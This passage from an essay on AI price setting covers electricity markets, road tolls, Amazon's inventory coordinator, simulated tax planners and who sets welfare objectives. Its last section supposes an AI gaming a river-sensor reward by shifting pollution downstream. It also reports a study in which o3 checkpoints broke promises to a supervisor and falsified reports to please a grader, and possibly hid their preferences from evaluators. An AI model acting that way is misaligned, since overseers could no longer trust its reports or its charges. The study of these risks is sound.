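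PJM therefore tests whether it could relieve a full line without a particular supplier and two others. If it couldn't, PJM can hold that supplier to an offer based on the supplier's costs. So PJM needs reliable information about costs where competition fails to reveal them, as Pigovian Max would when dealing with a monopolist.

Monitoring Analytics, an independent company, watches PJM's markets for manipulation. It judged that the structure of PJM's local markets was not competitive in 2025, but that suppliers' behaviour and the overall results were. Even so, it attributed $6.35 of the average price of $50.73 per megawatt-hour to items it classes as related to market power. PJM has not adopted its recommendation to use cost-based offers for every supplier that fails the test. Monitoring Analytics reached the same overall verdict on the energy market for the first nine months of 2026 in *Market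 Monitor Finds PJM Wholesale Electricity Markets Competitive* (2026).

### Is this Lange's planning board?

Pirrong brings up electricity in his attack on AI planning. He writes that over about 30 years, electricity systems around the world have adopted methods that resemble the market socialism of Lerner and Lange "in crucial ways". A contributor to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, goes further, calling these markets central planning and saying they suffer from the knowledge problem. Knowledge Problem's *An attempt to remedy the consequences of a distortionary policy* describes the grid operators as governing a shared resource with no outside competitor. It also describes limits on what the operators can know about how flexible customers are and how much those customers value reliable power.

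On this reading, electricity is evidence against planning, because pricing even one unusually uniform good requires detailed bids, side payments and a permanent watchdog. Pricing everything in an economy would require far more.

The opposite reading is that Lange was largely right about what a central body can do. The grid operator finds, within minutes, prices that private traders probably could not find themselves, for a network on which every trade affects the others. Grid operators adjust hundreds of related prices at once, by different amounts, throughout the day, which Hayek doubted a board could do.

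Each reading is partly right, but electricity markets are stronger evidence that prices can be computed than that a central operator can gather the knowledge needed to compute them. Power station owners use what they know about their fuel and machinery to set their bids, so the operator doesn't have to discover it. They also buy fuel and equipment at prices set in outside markets, and they keep their profits. Mises accepted that even state enterprises could calculate under such conditions.

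Getting new power stations built is a harder test than running existing ones. In a separate auction, PJM pays owners to promise that their capacity will be available in a future year. The cost of capacity rose from $2.8 billion in 2024 to $10.6 billion in 2025. *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026) quotes Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy, who said the latest auction showed that the system doesn't bring new capacity online. But the auction had reached a price cap, so this is partly evidence about what happens when officials stop a price from rising.

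Most households don't pay the hourly prices, so precise prices do little to change how they use electricity. *The Efficiency of Dynamic Electricity Prices* (van Benthem) studied all seven US wholesale markets and estimated that the two most common time-varying plans for retail customers each correct only about 10% of the mispricing. More complex plans based on past prices often made things worse. Charging customers the live price, with a ceiling to protect them, could capture most of the possible gains.

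The wholesale price also covers only some of the harm that electricity causes. It includes congestion automatically, because the software models the lines. It includes carbon dioxide only if power stations have to pay for their emissions, as they do in some of PJM's states. According to Monitoring Analytics, carbon charges accounted for $2.23 of the average price in 2025. The software can pass on a carbon charge accurately to every place and hour, but it can't calculate what the charge should be.

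### Tolls on real roads

New York began charging most cars $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street in the daytime on January 5, 2025. The state's transport authority reported that about 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year, a drop of about 11%. In *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*, Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025) used Google Maps data to compare New York with other cities and found that traffic in the zone moved more than a tenth faster than it would have without the charge. Traffic also sped up on roads outside the zone that drivers use to reach it, so the charge did not just move congestion elsewhere.

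Researchers at Cornell University estimated that daily peak levels of fine particles in the zone fell by 22% in the first six months. This is surprisingly large for an 11% cut in traffic, because vehicles are only one source of fine particles. The effect on speed is easier to trust, since many phones measure it directly.

New York's transport authority had approved a $15 congestion charge, which Governor Kathy Hochul paused in 2024 and then brought back at $9. State law required the scheme to raise enough revenue to support $15 billion of investment in public transport. Nobody calculated the $9 from the delay that one more car causes. The results show that drivers respond to a charge, but not that $9 is the right amount. The charge has only a day rate and a much lower night rate, so it can't vary with the delay from hour to hour.

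In Minnesota, drivers travelling alone can pay a toll to use the MnPASS lanes, which are faster than the free lanes beside them. An algorithm measures how crowded the paid lanes are and adjusts the toll every three minutes. It raises the toll as the lanes fill up, to deter drivers and keep traffic moving.

Michael Janson and David Levinson's *HOT or Not* (2014) tested how drivers respond to tolls by changing the prices in three field experiments. When the toll rose, more drivers chose the paid lane. One likely explanation is that drivers couldn't see the road ahead and took a high toll as a sign that the free lanes were jammed. Drivers paid roughly $60–120 for each hour they saved, several times the official value of time.

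A price setter that tests a charge by watching how people respond could misread such behaviour. It might conclude that drivers value their time extremely highly and set tolls far too high elsewhere. Showing drivers the expected travel time next to the toll would help separate the two effects, because drivers would no longer have to guess the delay from the price.

The Minnesota algorithm also doesn't compute a full social price, because it protects speeds in the paid lane without counting the delay to people in the free lanes.

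### Capacity prices inside Amazon

Amazon has to decide how much of each product to order, and all its products share the same limited warehouse space and workers. If software chose each order separately, too many goods could arrive at once. Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, describe a solution in *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (2024). A neural network called the neural coordinator forecasts a price for capacity in each coming period, and the buying software treats that price as a cost.

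Suppose one more toaster would add $3 to expected profit and take up 2 cubic feet. If the internal price of space is $1 per cubic foot, the software orders the toaster. If the price rises to $2, it doesn't, though a small, profitable product such as headphones may still be worth ordering. The coordinator has to predict which prices will keep the total space used within the limit, but it doesn't have to choose between toasters and headphones.

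Amazon's history contains only one sequence of capacity limits, which is too little to train or test such a system. Eisenach and colleagues therefore generated many other plausible limits and replayed past demand under them. The neural coordinator learns to produce prices directly, whereas a more traditional controller would repeatedly solve for new prices from forecasts. In these replays, the coordinator and a buying policy trained by reinforcement learning earned more and kept closer to the limits than standard methods, with improvements of up to 50%.

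The published results come from replays, not a live warehouse. They also leave out the incentive problem, because all the buying software serves Amazon and none of it gains by exaggerating how much space it needs. The coordinator is closer to Lange's board than PJM is, because it posts prices and lets separate decision-makers respond. But like Walmart's planning system, it relies on outside markets for the prices of what Amazon buys and sells.

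Related work at Amazon coordinates planning systems that can't all respond to a price in the same way. In *Consensus Planning with Primal, Dual, and Proximal Agents* (2024), Maggiar, Dicker and Mahoney combine systems that receive a price and return a plan with others that receive a plan and return its marginal value. They prove that, under certain conditions, the systems converge on a common plan. This is useful for a large organisation that can't rebuild all its software. An economy-wide price setter would also have to coordinate systems that respond differently, but on a much larger scale.

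### Simulated tax planners

The best-known early simulation is the AI Economist, which Stephan Zheng and colleagues published in its final form in 2022. Simulated workers gathered materials, traded and built houses, while an AI planner learned to set income tax rates. In a 2020 version, the planner's taxes scored 16% higher than those set by a standard formula from tax theory on a combined measure of equality and output. The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes.

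A successor, *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), replaces those workers with up to 100 language-model agents whose incomes and backgrounds follow US census data. Another language model proposes the tax schedule. This schedule produced higher total welfare than the standard formula, and the gains were larger when the simulated workers voted periodically. These workers have more varied preferences than the old ones, but language models don't reliably reflect how much real people value things, so the tax that works best in the simulation may not be best for Americans.

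Both planners tax income. A method called Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax comes closer to social prices, because it tries to charge agents for the harm they do. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, train a tax planner alongside the agents it taxes. At each step, the planner sees the state of the simulated world, every agent's action and every agent's reward. It then chooses a tax rate and a share of the tax revenue for each agent:

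net payment to an agent = its share × total tax collected − its tax rate × its own reward

The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards, so it learns to favour taxes that raise the total.

One test is a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one player must pull a lever so that the other can open a door. The player who opens the door earns 10 points, and the one who pulls the lever loses 1. Without taxes, each player waits for the other to pull the lever. Suppose the planner takes 4 points from the player who opens the door and gives them to the one who pulls the lever. The first player then ends up with 6 points and the second with 3, so both gain.

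The best possible total is 9 points with two players, and 8 with three players if two must pull levers. (Hua and colleagues print these totals in reverse order.) Their method reached the best result in both versions, and the players escaped in a single step. Ordinary learning agents without the planner failed completely.

In a harder game called Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they pick. Waste builds up and stops apples from growing, but cleaning it earns no points. With two agents, the planner came close to the best total on both a small and a larger map, though several rival methods also did well on the small one. With five agents, it did better than the three rival methods tested. In one example, one agent only cleaned, two split their time between cleaning and picking, and two only picked. The planner taxed the pickers heavily and rewarded the cleaner.

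#### Does the formula charge the right amount?

Hua and colleagues argue that the planner's taxes approximate an optimal charge, which they define as:

charge = best possible total welfare − total welfare after the agent's action

The second term assumes that all the other agents do what is best for the group. Hua and colleagues add this amount to the agent's reward, but their proof requires subtracting it. The amount is never negative, because the best possible total can't be smaller than the actual one, so adding it would reward agents for doing damage.

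Changing the sign still doesn't give a true Pigouvian tax, because total welfare includes the agent's own gain. The second driver on the crowded road gains $4 by travelling and costs other people $6, so total welfare falls by $2. A charge of $2 would leave the driver $2 better off for making the trip. The correct formula leaves out the agent's own reward:

charge = others' welfare at the best outcome − others' welfare after the agent's action

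This gives $6, and the driver stays at home.

The mistake undermines the claim that the learned taxes must approximate the right social price. It does not invalidate the results of the games, because the planner in them learns by trial which taxes raise the total and never calculates the charge from the formula.

The design also assumes away most of the problems raised in the calculation debate. The planner sees every reward, so it doesn't need to gather dispersed knowledge, and the agents have no chance to misreport. All the rewards are in points that the planner can add up, so nobody has to decide how a lost apple compares with a dirty river. The planner can make serious mistakes over many rounds of training without hurting anyone. The computation is small, with at most five agents, but Hua and colleagues still list reducing it as future work.

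### A planner against two markets

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a planner with markets in simulated economies with 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner observes demand with some error, calculates how much each sector must produce, and gives priority to essential goods. In the ordinary market, firms respond to prices that rise when demand exceeds supply. A "meta-market" adds stronger trading and hedging between firms.

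He scored each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and administrative cost. Lower scores are better.

| System | Average loss in ten training economies | Average loss in five test economies |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Meta-market | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Ordinary market | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The planner won in all of these economies, and in five cases where a search program looked for conditions that would make it lose. In a simulated fuel crisis, it scored 0.08 for unmet essential demand, compared with 0.78 for the ordinary market.

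Fernández Salguero himself says that this does not show planning to be better, and gives several reasons:

- The planner uses the table of which goods go into which other goods. The market firms don't use it, so the systems aren't working with the same technology.
- In a typical simulated economy, 40.7% of sectors have no firm at all. The market can hardly meet demand for goods that nobody makes.
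- The program sets the planner's violations of people's rights to zero instead of testing for them.
- The test economies are mostly of the same types as the training ones.
- The test of honest reporting uses a penalty that deters one particular kind of exaggeration, and doesn't show that honesty is always the best policy.

The missing firms alone could explain much of the gap. The simulation also treats innovation as a penalty that varies with outside disruption, so firms can't invent better products that planners might overlook. It therefore can't test Hayek's argument about discovery. It is mainly useful as a starting point for a fairer comparison, in which both systems would have the same production methods and have to find out the same facts.

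### What the working systems have in common

PJM, the tolls and Amazon's coordinator each price something narrow: a megawatt-hour at a particular place, a trip into part of a city or on one lane, a cubic foot of storage. Instruments or company records can quickly show the price setter the relevant effects, such as a full transmission line or a slower lane. A regulator would get much worse feedback about a pesticide that poisons a fishing ground over decades.

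They also leave much of the valuation to others. PJM's prices come from bids that commit the bidder to buy or sell, and drivers decide whether a trip is worth the toll. Amazon's coordinator has no outside bidders, but it can judge orders by the profit they bring. Even these sources of information must be used with care, as the inflated start-up costs and the puzzling response to Minnesota's tolls show.

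Nitrogen in a river would meet some of these conditions, but the people downstream make no bids, and none of these systems has had to determine what a cleaner river is worth to them. PJM's software takes the price of carbon from the rules that states impose on power stations, and New York's officials chose the $9 charge. These systems are good evidence that a computer can apply a charge for harm in great detail once somebody has decided how much the harm matters.

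## Who would decide what the prices aim at?

Before an economy-wide price setter could charge for a harm, someone would have to decide how much that harm matters. These decisions together define an objective function, the formula for social welfare that the system is designed to maximise. Even the $6 toll relies on one. The toll is the sum of other drivers' losses in dollars, so a dollar lost counts the same whether the driver is rich or poor.

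### Whose dollars count?

Suppose an airport can send its night flights over either of two neighbourhoods with equal numbers of households. The noise disturbs people equally in both. A household in the rich neighbourhood would pay $50 to avoid a noisy night, and a household in the poor one would pay $10, because it has less money. If the price setter charges airlines according to households' willingness to pay, all the flights go over the poor neighbourhood.

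The case for this outcome is that it leaves more to share. Each rich household could pay a poor one $30 a night, and both would be $20 better off than if the flights went over the rich neighbourhood. The outcome passes Barone's test, which requires only that the winners be able to compensate the losers. This is a good argument if somebody makes the payment, but otherwise the poor households lose sleep without compensation.

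Another option is to weight each group's dollars by its income, since an extra dollar usually matters more to a poor household. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) argues that standard analysis puts too much emphasis on efficiency and too little on actual welfare. The British government has an official formula, in HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), which uses incomes adjusted for household size:

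welfare weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)¹·³

Suppose the national median is $40,000, and the two neighbourhoods' medians are $100,000 and $20,000. The exponent reflects how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and the choice of flight path depends on it.

| Exponent | Noisy night, poor household | Noisy night, rich household | Flights go over |
|---|---|---|---|
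| 0 (all dollars equal) | $10 | $50 | The poor neighbourhood |
| 1.0 | $20 | $20 | Either |
| 1.3 | $25 | $15 | The rich neighbourhood |

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for almost the same quantity and cites estimates of up to 1.5. The Treasury therefore uses two values, and in this example one gives a tie while the other results in moving every flight.

Governments rarely apply such weights. *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?* (2026) examined 907 official cost-benefit analyses from 2016 to 2020 and found weights in five British ones and none from the United States or the European Union. The US government encouraged agencies to use weights in November 2023 but rescinded that guidance in January 2025 (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). The White House budget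 director then revoked a companion document and restored the 1992 version (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). If an airport had based its charges on US guidance, these changes might have moved its flights to the rich neighbourhood and then back within two years.

HM Treasury requires officials to show weighted and unweighted results side by side, so that ministers can see what difference the weights make. A price setter can also report both figures, but it can charge only one.

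Weights can also reduce earnings, which their supporters may overlook. Hemel (2024), in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*, points out that rules favouring people with lower incomes usually make it less worthwhile to earn more. Suppose weighted charges leave a household $50 worse off for every extra $1,000 it earns. With an income tax of 30%, it now keeps $650 of each extra $1,000 instead of $700, or about 7% less. If people reduce their earnings by a quarter of that percentage, a household on $60,000 earns about $1,070 less and pays about $320 less income tax. Hemel measures the harm by this lost tax revenue.

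Redistributing the same amount through income tax would discourage work in a similar way. But the weights do additional damage, because they send the flights to places where people would pay $50 to avoid them rather than places where people would pay $10. This favours unweighted prices combined with taxes and benefits, as long as the government does redistribute. If it doesn't, weights may be the only help that poor households get.

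A third option is to give everyone a right to some quiet, for example by limiting each neighbourhood to five noisy nights a month. Measured by willingness to pay, the harm is then $300 a month for each pair of households, compared with $100 if all the flights go over the poor neighbourhood. Supporters would say that sleep and health shouldn't depend on income. Opponents could reply that many poor households would rather have ten noisy nights and a cheque.

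Governments often use a simpler compromise and apply the same average value to everyone. The US Department of Transportation, for example, values a driver's time in traffic at $21.80 an hour, regardless of the driver's income. If the price setter valued a noisy night at $30 for every household, the charge would give airlines no reason to prefer either neighbourhood, and the price setter wouldn't need data on anyone's income.

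### Which harms count?

Some effects on other people probably shouldn't have a price. Suppose 50 worshippers would each pay $20 a month for a small, quiet temple, while 1,000 neighbours would each pay $2 a month to keep their religion out of the area. The neighbours would pay $2,000 in total and the worshippers only $1,000, so a price setter that counted every effect people would pay to avoid would set a price too high for the temple to exist.

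It could ignore any harm that disappears if people never learn about it. That would exclude the upset over the temple, which affects only neighbours who know it is there, while still counting noise from planes, which wakes people whether or not they know its source. But this rule would also exclude many harms that people want to count. In the water-quality survey, households were willing to pay $165 a year to clean up a watershed elsewhere, which some of them may never visit.

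Envy and competition for status are harder cases. If two candidates for a job each buy a $500 suit to look smarter than the other, neither gains an advantage and both are $500 poorer. A tax on expensive suits could leave both better off. But a candidate who prepares thoroughly for the interview also reduces the other's chances, and few people would want to tax that. Preparation may produce a better employee, whereas the suit probably doesn't. The price setter would have to make this distinction for many activities, often with little evidence.

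Parson would also let Max charge people for harming themselves. Max could raise the price of each further drink in an evening, then put the money towards the drinker's future health care or pension. This goes beyond a social price, which covers only effects on others. A personal AI assistant would learn what its user wants on reflection and pass only the relevant parts to Max, to avoid imposing someone else's idea of a good life. The user might still have trouble proving that the assistant had misjudged what they wanted.

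### Could voters set the objective?

Parson thinks a democracy could control Max by choosing a few numbers:

- how much extra weight to give people who are worse off
- how much weight to give the future
- how strongly to avoid risk
- how much to value the environment and other non-economic goods compared with consumption.

A legislature could set these and revise them from time to time, parties could campaign on them, or a jury of randomly selected citizens could decide. Parson expects the last number to affect the total size of the economy most, because production uses materials and energy, and using them damages the environment.

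Voters could understand choices like these, especially if an AI showed them the consequences. For example, it could show that an exponent of 1.3 would move the night flights and 1.0 would not. But the four numbers don't determine whether the neighbours' dislike of the temple counts, whether people have a right to quiet, or whether harm to foreigners matters as much as harm to citizens. Voters or their representatives would have to decide those questions separately.

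Parson suggests that a Max that only corrected market failures might not need an explicit formula for social welfare. But it would still have to add up harms to different people, and even simple addition favours some households over others, as the night flights show. Without a written formula, that choice would still be made but would be harder to see.

The boundary between the state and the economy would also become less clear. Max begins as a replacement for the market, but Parson finds that the corrective version looks more like a comprehensive regulator. Each extra task, such as protecting people from their own habits, makes it more like a government. Parson admits that an algorithm may be unable to run the economy for people's welfare without taking on many of the state's present responsibilities. People harmed by its decisions would need explanations, independent review and sometimes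 compensation, as they do when an agency makes a mistake.

### Lobbying and revenue

Public-choice economists, who study politics on the assumption that officials and lobbyists pursue their own interests, would expect interest groups to contest every number used to set the prices. Suppose ten farming companies spread a million tonnes of fertiliser a year beside rivers, and 3 kilograms of nitrogen from each tonne reach the water. If they persuade the price setter to lower its estimate of the harm from $30 to $25 a kilogram, they save $15 million a year, or $1.5 million each. If the government would otherwise have shared that money among ten million residents, each resident loses $1.50. The companies can afford to hire scientists and lawyers to argue for the lower estimate, and hardly any resident will write a letter opposing it.

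Parson considers capture the biggest risk in setting Max's objective. Max is supposed to stop firms from profiting from market power, but it would also create a single place where a small change could make somebody enormously rich. People might not notice the change, because Max would look neutral.

The best reply is that lobbyists already win exemptions, subsidies and lenient permits scattered through thousands of pages of law, and a published formula would be easier to check. If every farm is supposed to pay $30 per unit of measured run-off, a farm that pays less has either been billed wrongly or been given a favour. Anyone could also see if the $30 were cut to $25, just as people could see and argue about the cut in New York's planned congestion charge from $15 to $9.

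This reply is much stronger for the value placed on a kilogram than for the model that estimates how many kilograms reach the river. Few voters could spot a biased assumption about soil, and publishing the billions of numbers inside a neural network would not help them. Outside scientists would need the data, permission to run the model themselves and a record of every change. Rival AI systems could do much of this checking cheaply. Basing charges on direct measurements wherever possible would also leave fewer assumptions to lobby over.

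The price setter's own government may also be tempted to overcharge, because charges raise money. On Kansas State's imaginary road, the right toll is $4.34. If each extra dollar of toll kept removing the same number of cars, the toll that raised the most money would be about $17.40. That toll would raise more than twice as much as the right one, but it would keep half of the original 1,600 cars off the road, including many whose trips were worth making. Paying the revenue out equally to all citizens would remove the treasury's reason to overcharge, but voters who rarely drive would then gain from a high toll.

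### From prices to political power

A government that controls prices can use them against its opponents. It could raise what a newspaper pays for paper and electricity, or exaggerate the congestion caused by a rival party's rallies in order to charge more for them. Parson warns that it may be a small step from pricing clear harms to rewarding conformity, piety or obedience to the current authorities.

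Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe several ways economic centralisation can become political power. Large organisations can spend more on lobbying. If they also run the AI systems that people use to search for and summarise news, they can influence public debate. And if AI gives people less reason to invest in education, fewer of them may have the skills to take part in politics. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think the danger depends less on centralisation itself than on whether anyone can hold the people in charge to account.

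The first two routes mainly concern private companies. A public price setter wouldn't need to lobby for power over other firms, because it would already have that power. This makes independent courts and a free press more important, and is another reason to base charges on actions instead of on who performs them. If every vehicle pays the same toll at a given time and place, the price setter has less room to punish a critic.

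Rejecting a public price setter wouldn't remove the danger. Parson points out that private owners of powerful AI could also accumulate economic and political power, with each gain making the next easier, and voters would have no direct way to change the aims of the owners' systems.

### An AI that pursues the measure

Even if a legislature chose a good objective and nobody corrupted it, the AI might pursue something else. It can't observe welfare directly, so its developers would have to train it on a measure of it. Suppose they reward it for low nitrogen readings at ten points along a river. It could earn a high score by charging farms upstream of the sensors heavily and farms downstream of the last sensor nothing. Its reports would show a cleaner river, but the pollution would have moved downstream, where nobody measured it.

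Some evidence suggests that AI models can learn to aim at the score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. It examined whether the model did what its developers wanted or what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward. The two are usually impossible to tell apart, because the grader normally rewards what the developers want.

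The researchers separated them by training two copies of the model on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task no matter what, and OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to complete its coding task.

| Version of the model | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
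|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended much more on the grader's apparent preferences. The result was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators. Across 14 coding tests, the model also became more likely on average to follow the grader's preferences on trivial matters, such as which quotation marks to use. Its behavior changed much less when other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, were in conflict.

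This doesn't show that an AI price setter would cheat. The tests mostly used short programming tasks, the increase was weak or uncertain on some of them, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. o3 is much less capable than today's best models, and the study used versions without the safety training that companies give models before release. A price setter that only multiplied measured run-off by a value set in law would have little opportunity to cheat.

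The risk is greater if the AI estimates harms itself and its developers train it to score well on them. A trial in one industry might then reveal nothing, because a system aiming for a good score would behave well wherever evaluators were looking. Evaluators could adapt the study's method by training one copy to believe that its grader rewards revenue and another to believe that it rewards low pollution, while telling both that the legislature wants accurate charges. If the two copies set different charges for the same farm, the developers would have a warning. Matching charges would be weaker evidence of safety, because Højmark and colleagues caution that a more capable model might recognise that its beliefs had been altered and hide its real preferences. Evaluators would also need to measure the river at places the AI had no information about.
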